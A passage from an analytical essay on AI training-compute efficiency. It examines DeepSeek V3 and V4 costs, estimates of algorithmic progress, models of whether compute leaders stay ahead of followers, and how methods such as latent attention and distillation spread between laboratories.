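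DeepSeek's published experiments give some idea of how much the sum leaves out. The company reports eight test runs for just two of its techniques, load balancing and multi-token prediction. If operations are proportional to the parameters in use times the number of tokens, those eight runs took about 11 percent as many operations as the final run. Laboratories also run many tests that they never publish. The sum covers only V3's own training, so it also excludes the cost of an earlier R1-series reasoning model that generated some of the examples for V3's post-training. American officials have alleged that the use of American models' outputs hid part of the true cost as well.

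The $5.6 million is the cost of training V3 once the method has been worked out, and DeepSeek's wider spending must have been far higher. Heim and Huang say DeepSeek operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. At $2 an hour, renting 50,000 chips for a year would cost nearly $900 million, though many would have been serving users.

That figure is the right one for comparing final runs. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family. According to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final run of Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times V3's total. At $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $62 million.

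Most of the difference comes from mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 does. The gap in chip-hours is about the same as the gap in operations, which suggests DeepSeek's H800s did roughly as much useful work per hour as Meta's H100s. Low precision and careful scheduling seem to have made up for the H800's slower links.

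How closely the two models matched depends on the test. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V3 led by 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 87.1 to 84.4 on MMLU. But Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 0.542 against 0.548. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of V3's lead in those subjects but may help less with other skills.

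### Was V3 on trend?

Defenders of the controls replied that V3 was no surprise. Heim and Huang wrote that its reported costs were not unprecedented given how quickly algorithms had been improving. Epoch AI made the same point, citing its estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued along similar lines in a January 2025 essay. Josephson quotes him as saying that every leading company regularly finds improvements that multiply the value of its compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. On those figures, two improvements by a factor of 2 and five by a factor of 1.2 would together give about a tenfold saving. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has an interest in making DeepSeek's achievement look ordinary. Outsiders also cannot check what Anthropic or other companies have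 found in private.

The claim fails if V3 is compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, five months before V3. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for the same performance should have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 in those five months, and a tenfold saving should have taken 25 months. Even at 37-fold a year, the top of Whitfill and colleagues' very wide range, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 4.5.

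Llama may be the wrong comparison, though, because the trend describes the best methods available and Llama's conservative design was behind them. Researchers had published mixture-of-experts language models by 2021, but Meta chose not to use the technique.

GPT-4, the model to which RAND likened V3, is a fairer comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 21 months before V3. Over that period, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 6.8-fold at Epoch AI's rate and 6.2-fold at RAND's eight-month halving time. V3's pre-training took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, at about 250 billion per token. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about $2 \times 10^{25}$, which would be a little over five times V3's total.

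V3 was also better than the original GPT-4. In a test on difficult user requests, another AI model rated V3's answers above GPT-4's more than 85 percent of the time. The saving at equal ability was therefore more than fivefold, which puts V3 on the trend or moderately ahead of it.

Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his side needed twice the computing power for the same results, and twice again because it used data less efficiently. Together, these would make $A_L/A_F$ equal to 4 in the earlier formula. Liang was explaining why he needed more chips, so he had a reason to stress the efficiency gap, but his estimate fits the suggestion that American laboratories had similar or better unpublished methods.

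The point that V3's efficiency gains were on trend is a good reply to the claim that V3 broke the relationship between compute and capability, but a much weaker reply to the substitution argument, which relies only on the ordinary trend.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's later techniques mostly reduce the compute needed to run models, especially on long texts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention to avoid this. A small component called an indexer uses little compute to score the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones.

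V4, released in 2026, also compresses the stored keys and values that the model attends to. It has two versions. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Most layers alternate between two methods. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer to pick the most relevant entries (1,024 in Pro). The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, the first method quickly scans 250,000 entries and gives full attention to about 1,150 in Pro, while the second gives full attention to about 8,000.

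DeepSeek estimates that, at that length, Pro needs 27 percent of the operations and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs for each new token, although Pro has more parameters in use. It estimates that Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache. The savings are smaller for short texts.

V4 also lowers precision further, storing the experts' parameters in four bits after a stage of training that adapts the model to the coarser numbers. This saves memory but not calculation time, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects a gain of up to a third on future hardware, so buyers of the newest chips would again benefit most. A finer-grained version of the communication schedule sends the experts' work in small waves, which made the models run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in ordinary use.

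The savings in training are harder to see. Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek ran on the base models, before post-training, though it did worse on several in mathematics and code. If operations are again proportional to parameters in use times tokens, Flash's pre-training took about three quarters as many as V3's. A threefold yearly gain would have cut operations by much more over that time, even allowing for Flash's better scores. DeepSeek seems to have used the improvement to reduce the computation needed to run the model rather than to train it. It trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, and Flash uses about a third as many parameters per token when it runs. Pro took about three times as many operations as V3, which is still less than a third of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

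The V3 report gives the chip model, the number of chips and the hours used, but the V4 paper's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training give none of these. Without them, there is no basis for calculating a training cost like the widely cited figure for V3. DeepSeek tested V4's communication schedule on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend processors, and released the code for the Nvidia version. It also calls its own machines a "GPU cluster", while it calls Huawei's processors NPUs. These details are weak evidence that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia.

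## How a shared efficiency gain helps leaders and followers

Most of the methods that let DeepSeek train V3 on H800s would also have helped a lab with H100s. In 2023, a year before V3, Pilz and colleagues analysed what happens when the same efficiency improvement reaches every developer. They concluded that everyone benefits but the largest spenders usually stay ahead.

### One gain, two effects

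"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" relates a developer's spending on training to the performance of the resulting AI model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient, a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

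Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a large company spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller one spends $100 million and a private individual spends $1 million. A new capability would cost $2 billion to train today, and the cost falls threefold each year. The large company can afford it after 8 months, the smaller one after 33 months and the individual after about seven years. By then the large company's $1 billion buys 1,000 times the effective compute that the capability requires.

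The capability eventually spreads to everyone, but the largest spender has it to itself for the first 25 months. This lead matters most when a skill appears abruptly after a small increase in compute, as three-digit addition did in language models, because competitors then cannot offer even a weaker version.

Chinese laboratories cannot lawfully buy the newest chips, so they miss much of the efficiency gain that comes from hardware. The gains they have in common with American laboratories are mostly algorithmic.

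### Exceptions in the model

The example assumes that spending is constant, that every developer has the same efficiency and that each can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. Investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, which widens their lead. Secret algorithms and the chips that Google, Meta and Amazon design for themselves widen it too. But some developers also sell access to their models, publish the weights or have them stolen, which gives smaller actors capabilities that they could not afford to develop.

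A ceiling on performance can end the lead. The ceiling in digit recognition was technical, but others are practical. A device that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing when its model learns rarer words, and a filter that already catches most abusive messages gains little from a better model. Even without a ceiling, steeply diminishing returns can let smaller developers catch up.

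In direct contests, by contrast, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. A trading firm whose algorithm is slightly faster than its rivals' may take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs only to beat the lawyer on the other side. The largest spenders could dominate such fields even if everyone else's models were nearly as good. They may also keep their customers after losing their advantage, because switching is costly.

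### Catching up and moving the frontier

Pilz and colleagues use a single curve, so any shift both reduces the compute needed for old capabilities and brings new ones within reach. Many real improvements do much more of one than the other. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore separates two rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The catch-up rate is how fast compute requirements fall for a level of capability already reached. The frontier rate is the capability gain that better methods give a developer trying to reach a level nobody has reached.

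Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, has a strong access effect and almost no performance effect. It reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance but doesn't help the leader go beyond it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, but only after someone had trained BERT.

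Other improvements favour the leader. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the earlier standard design for language models, at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If two laboratories with those amounts of compute both switched from LSTMs to transformers, the larger one's advantage in effective compute would grow from 30 times to about 120 times. The experiments were tiny by modern training standards, though, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

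The frontier rate is much harder to measure than the catch-up rate, which researchers can measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To know how far better methods have advanced the frontier, they would have to know how well old methods would have worked at today's scale, and nobody has spent the money to find out.

### How fast the measured rates are

The usual historical figure for growth in the algorithmic efficiency of pre-training is about threefold a year, from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation on updated data gives a 95 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate also assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient. A critic has shown that this assumption could make it much too low or much too high, and that the true growth rate is perhaps nine times slower.

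*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) develops a different objection, which arises from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Suppose the advantage of transformers over LSTMs were ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A developer that adopted transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger models would seem to have improved its algorithms another tenfold.

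The 2026 essay's author, who disclaims any expertise, guesses that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The author checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73. The author attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better algorithms (5-fold), better engineering (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the total saving comes from a real case of catching up, and the yearly rate is slower than the usual estimate.

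Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models over many years, although most benchmarks become too easy within a few. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and the formula

$\text{score} = \sigma(s_b(K_m - D_b))$

Here $K_m$ is the capability of a model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of a benchmark, $s_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. By relating capability on this scale to training compute, they estimated that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year. The estimate ranged from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family, and two other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

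A single number for capability is a simplification. Claude models, for example, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which would make efficiency seem to improve faster than it does in ordinary use. Most leading companies do not publish how much compute they use.

Scher looked only at the catch-up rate, for models released from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgment of which levels were most informative.

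The lines for individual levels fell by between 2-fold and about 30,000-fold a year. A reader argued in the comments that the result was due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models, which reduced the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection.

The reader's other objections still stand. Newer models may have seen the test questions in training, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Even so, the reader expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model on the index to fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold for catch-up, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

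The last column below shows how long a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would take to reach the leader's current level.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 15 months |
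| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 12 months |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 7 months |

The higher figures come from more recent models and include more of the gains from post-training and model-generated data. A rate closer to tenfold than threefold therefore seems plausible in recent years for capability levels that someone has already reached, though the evidence is weak. This strengthens the substitution argument, which concerns fixed levels. It isn't evidence that better methods advance the frontier equally fast, because much of the difference could come from imitating existing models, which takes less compute.

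### The convergence argument

The multiplier argument also assumes that a lead in effective compute will keep producing a meaningful lead in performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) dispute this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, arguing that laboratories with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones because returns to compute diminish.

They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the second's 14-fold. The loss of each follows the scaling law, with an exponent of 0.155, so the gap between them is

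$\Delta L = a E_F^{-0.155} - a E_L^{-0.155}$

At first the gap widens, because the leader's loss falls faster. But the leader has less and less removable loss left, while the follower still has plenty. Under the formula, the gap is widest after 3.3 years, when the leader spends 70 times as much as the follower. The gap then shrinks, eventually by about 19 percent a year, even though the spending ratio keeps growing. If export controls denied the follower all progress in hardware, the gap would still eventually shrink by about 15 percent a year.

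The date of the turning point is much less certain than its existence. With the smaller exponent from an earlier scaling law, the gap peaks only after about ten years. The exponent also applies to predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, methods that now matter a great deal at the frontier.

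Loss is also hard to interpret. By one calculation, if two models' losses differ by 0.01, an ideal judge would need about 265 tokens of text to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. A gap of 0.001 would take ten times as many tokens. As the gap shrinks, readers of ordinary text would soon fail to notice any difference. But a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in mathematical skill, because arithmetic, for example, accounts for very few of the tokens in ordinary text.

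Their evidence from actual models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the best model's lead over the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. But among open models of a given size, the gap to the leader seemed constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive. The price comparison is also weak evidence about laboratories that are short of chips, since a company with huge clusters can train a large model and distil it into a cheap one.

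### When a constant ratio of compute leaves a constant gap

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers and two colleagues, shows that the result depends on how one measures capability. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score, if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a maximum, the gap may stay open or widen.

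Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and efficiency gains multiply the effective compute of both by the same amount, so the ratio stays constant. Their models do tasks made up of many steps, and each tenfold increase in effective compute halves a model's chance of getting a step wrong. At the start, the follower's model gets 20 percent of steps wrong and the leader's 10 percent. A model with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so it finishes half of such tasks when $n$ is about $0.69/\varepsilon$.

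| Shared gain so far | Steps right (follower, leader) | Gap in steps right | Gap in halvings of error | Task length at 50% success (follower, leader) | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 90% | 10 points | 1 | 3.1, 6.6 steps | 3.5 steps |
| 10× | 90%, 95% | 5 points | 1 | 6.6, 13.5 steps | 6.9 steps |
| 100× | 95%, 97.5% | 2.5 points | 1 | 13.5, 27.4 steps | 13.9 steps |
| 1,000× | 97.5%, 98.75% | 1.25 points | 1 | 27.4, 55.1 steps | 27.7 steps |

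As both laboratories become more efficient, the gap between them narrows in the share of steps they get right, stays the same in halvings of error, and widens in the length of task they can finish. The follower reaches each of the leader's figures exactly one row later, so it lags by the same number of efficiency gains on every measure.

Real progress could be faster or slower than this. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute under standard scaling laws, while Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon results imply that doubling task length takes about five times the compute. Either figure would change the size of the gaps but not their direction.

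If the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's stays constant, the gap between them on a performance measure stays the same when the measure rises with the logarithm of effective compute, shrinks when it rises more slowly, and grows when it rises faster. The absolute gap in loss shrinks. With an exponent of 0.155 and a constant tenfold ratio, the leader's removable loss is always 30 percent lower than the follower's, but if both laboratories' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the absolute gap shrinks by about a third each year.

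If the ratio grows, as in the MIT papers, the gap closes on fewer measures. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap on a measure without a maximum then closes only if the measure rises more slowly than $\log \log E$. Squaring $E$ adds only a fixed amount to $\log \log E$, and few useful measures rise that slowly. On a logarithmic measure, such as halvings of error, the gap stays constant if the ratio does and widens if the ratio grows.

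They illustrate this with METR's time horizon. The leader and follower start level at the release of GPT-4, after which the leader triples its spending each year and the follower's stays constant. They assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months. After five years, the leader completes 96 percent of one-hour tasks and the follower 69 percent. After ten years, the leader completes nearly all of them and the follower 97 percent, although the leader now spends 59,000 times as much. Between year five and year ten, the gap in time horizon grows from 35 hours to about 14,000 hours. These estimates are stylised, and time horizons have recently doubled faster than every seven months, but the example shows that one trend can support both conclusions.

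Neither measure suits every purpose. Chess programs can keep improving against one another, but any cheap smartphone now plays better than the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger engine. Many commercial uses are like this, and so are some dangerous ones, such as guiding a novice through a laboratory protocol. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for these uses, limits on compute can delay a rival but not stop it permanently.

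Unlike benchmark scores, the number of AI workers a company can run has no ceiling. A contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks depends on which side is better at the time, so a small lead can decide it even while the scores converge. Convergence may also take long enough for a temporary lead to matter, because on every measure that eventually converges, the gap between a fixed budget and a growing one widens before it narrows.

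## Whether efficiency gains spread to every lab

The multiplier argument assumes that leaders and followers end up about equally efficient, so that $A_L/A_F$ is close to 1. That depends on how much each lab's methods spread to its rivals.

A laboratory's efficiency can be written as the product of two parts, $A = P \times S$. $P$ is the gain from published methods, which any competent laboratory can use, and $S$ is the gain from methods that its rivals do not have. Between two laboratories $P$ cancels, which leaves

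$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \frac{S_L}{S_F}$

A lab that publishes a method moves it from $S$ to $P$ and loses the advantage once its rivals adopt it. It can keep its own $S$ by publishing nothing, and it can still read everyone else's papers.

### The spread of latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, a method for shrinking the key-value cache, with its V2 model in May 2024. It used the method again in V3, at a much larger scale, according to *Through the Bottleneck* (2026). Other Chinese developers then adopted it. Moonshot AI used it in Kimi K2 in 2025, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, used it in GLM-5, released in February 2026.

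Z.ai had to adapt DeepSeek's method to use it well. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai trains with Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). With Muon, DeepSeek's design, which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, did worse than an older design that stores 2,048. Z.ai's engineers closed the gap by applying Muon to each attention head separately. They also used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, because DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the H800.

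Z.ai's model appeared 21 months after DeepSeek's paper. That gap overstates how long the knowledge took to spread, since a developer normally changes its attention design only when it trains a new model from scratch.

By June 2026, Z.ai was building on DeepSeek's work in its GLM-5.2 model, which combines latent attention with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. According to *LongStraw* (2026), only 21 of the model's 78 layers select earlier tokens themselves, and the other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selection. Z.ai has published the model's configuration, so DeepSeek can adopt this reuse method in its own models.

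DeepSeek itself started from American papers. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and multi-query attention, an earlier way to shrink the store of keys and values, in 2019. Multi-query attention spread slowly even after it was published. Josephson recounts that researchers first tested it on small models, which rarely ran short of memory, and that it became important only as models grew.

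It is unknown whether latent attention has reached the leading American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how attention works in their current models, and they may already have had something as good. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who credits Chinese laboratories with making attention about ten times simpler to compute, and says American ones at first put more compute into an inefficient technique. He may be right, but only the Chinese laboratories' methods are public.

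### Which way knowledge flows

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish both technical reports and model weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the methods behind their best models secret. Openness also varies within China and the United States. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing others, and that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models partly because of DeepSeek's success. Meta championed open models in 2024, but by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first.

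In the formula, Chinese openness raises $P$ for everyone, and American secrecy protects $S_L$. The leader therefore learns more from the follower's papers than the follower learns from the leader's, whereas the substitution argument depends on the opposite.

Private methods leak when researchers talk to one another or change jobs. But the movement of staff probably favours richer laboratories, which can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salary is about twice as high. Epoch AI also reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers move to laboratories with less compute, such as those who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. Moves from leading American laboratories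 to Chinese ones would matter most here, but Epoch AI gives no count of them.

Data suppliers may be a more important channel. Epoch AI pointed out in an earlier essay that if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are too similar to account for that, so the essay attributes much of the improvement to better training data. Developers that describe their architecture rarely release their data, which makes data harder to copy than latent attention, but other laboratories can buy data. The researcher Nathan Lambert reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that American data companies are selling to Chinese laboratories. Their products may include the same reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and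 error) that American laboratories use. Lambert is unsure how large this market is.

### Gains that grow with scale

A method that every lab knows may still help the lab with the most chips more than it helps the others. Two research groups have tried to measure how often this happens. Both used compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one.

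*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until a model is large. It classifies the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent and estimates from published results that they gave gains of 20 to 50 times and 7 to 11 times, respectively. It classifies layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which mark word order, as compute-independent and estimates a gain of about 1.7 times for each.

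They then ran their own tests on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 training steps, about a twelfth of full training. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
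|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (arranges attention to suit the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew, as the theory predicts. But they never helped at the scales tested, and two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two cannot establish a trend. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. On the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542) in the same number of steps, which should give a gain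 of at least 1 by the stated definition. The researchers did not test mixture of experts or the switch to the transformer, the two methods with the largest estimated gains.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from an MIT group, used even smaller models but more sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the training at each size. This made it possible to compare the slopes of the scaling curves. The paper compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, a design older than the transformer.

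The modern and retro transformers had almost the same slope, so the later improvements were worth about the same at every scale. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains from all the changes from the LSTM onwards gives 21.7 times, but the changes combined gave 7.9 times.

The transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's, which is why its advantage grows with compute. The group identified one other gain that grows with scale, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the improvements multiply as follows:

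- 352× from the transformer
- 3.7× from rebalancing size and data
- 2.6× from everything else they counted

Multiplied together, the efficiency gains come to about 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. A summary from MIT FutureTech, the group's laboratory, extrapolates to the larger models of 2025 and puts their share at 91 percent. With only $10^{16}$ operations of training compute, the same decade of algorithmic progress might have increased efficiency about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give from better hardware.

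On the paper's assumptions, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage therefore grows roughly as $C^{0.35}$, where $C$ is compute. By this rough estimate, when two laboratories switch from LSTMs to transformers, the one with ten times the compute gains about 2.2 times as much, and its lead in effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, grows from 10 times to 22.

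This widening happens only once, when the new method arrives. Both laboratories have used transformers for years, and the paper assumes that mixture of experts, a newer method, gives a constant twofold gain at any scale. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as scale-dependent, and neither group tested it. A leader can expect the extra advantage only when another change like the transformer comes along, and the MIT group found two scale-dependent changes in more than a decade.

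The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the extrapolation to recent models covers at least five orders of magnitude. It also objects that the study did not test better data, which it thinks explains the previous year's improvement in capabilities more easily than scale does, because training compute had grown little. When the MIT group varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the group acknowledges that few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference.

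If the largest gains appear only at scale, a lab short of chips might also fail to find them. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven research, disputes this. According to Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs anywhere are at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading lab, far more than independent researchers can get.

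The history of the two scale-dependent gains gives both sides some support. The MIT group detected the transformer's steeper curve with models that a university can train, though it knew in advance what to look for. But the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020 gave the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because the test models were too small. A developer using it at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance.

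Josephson's reply applies better to universities than to DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so it can run experiments on hundreds of chips. V3 also took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well above the $10^{23}$ at which Sanderson and colleagues expect mixture of experts to help most. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can thus find and use most scale-dependent methods, though it can run fewer of the experiments needed to find them.

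### Three routes for a lab with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether a lab could overcome a tenfold gap in compute spending. Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI examined three ways the poorer labs could try to catch up: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

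The argument that limited compute speeds up invention relies on examples such as latent attention and GRPO, DeepSeek's method for training models to reason by trial and error. Laboratories with less compute may also try riskier ideas, because a failed experiment uses less compute when the training run is small. But the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and Epoch AI thinks laboratories with more compute are more likely to innovate faster.

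The list of famous inventions is weak evidence that compute was the reason, as Epoch AI partly concedes. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that training the original transformer took about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is roughly a millionth of what V3 took. Google's researchers may have contributed more to the invention than its chips did.

Laboratories can copy each other's advances quickly. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, that scored 80 against AlphaFold's 90 on a standard measure of accuracy and may have used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$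 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Knowing that something is possible seems to save followers much of the search for a way to do it.

R1 is the best example for the substitution argument because it came close to o1, at least on some tests, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. But the compute figure for o1 is speculative, and R1 came a few months later. Followers also lose time to training, since a three-month run gives the leader three more months to improve. Copying has not freed followers from doing their own research either, as MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. Leaders can copy too, so Epoch AI doubts that copying helps the side with less compute much more than the side with more.

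### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, raises $A_F$ but not $A_L$, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The term originally meant training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, but an outsider normally sees only the text.

DeepSeek published an example in which it used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each.

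| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Because distillation preserves performance better on some benchmarks than on others, estimates of the compute it saves also vary enormously. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score only severalfold.

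Distillation seems to cut compute needs several-fold across a broad range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and in one comparison people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

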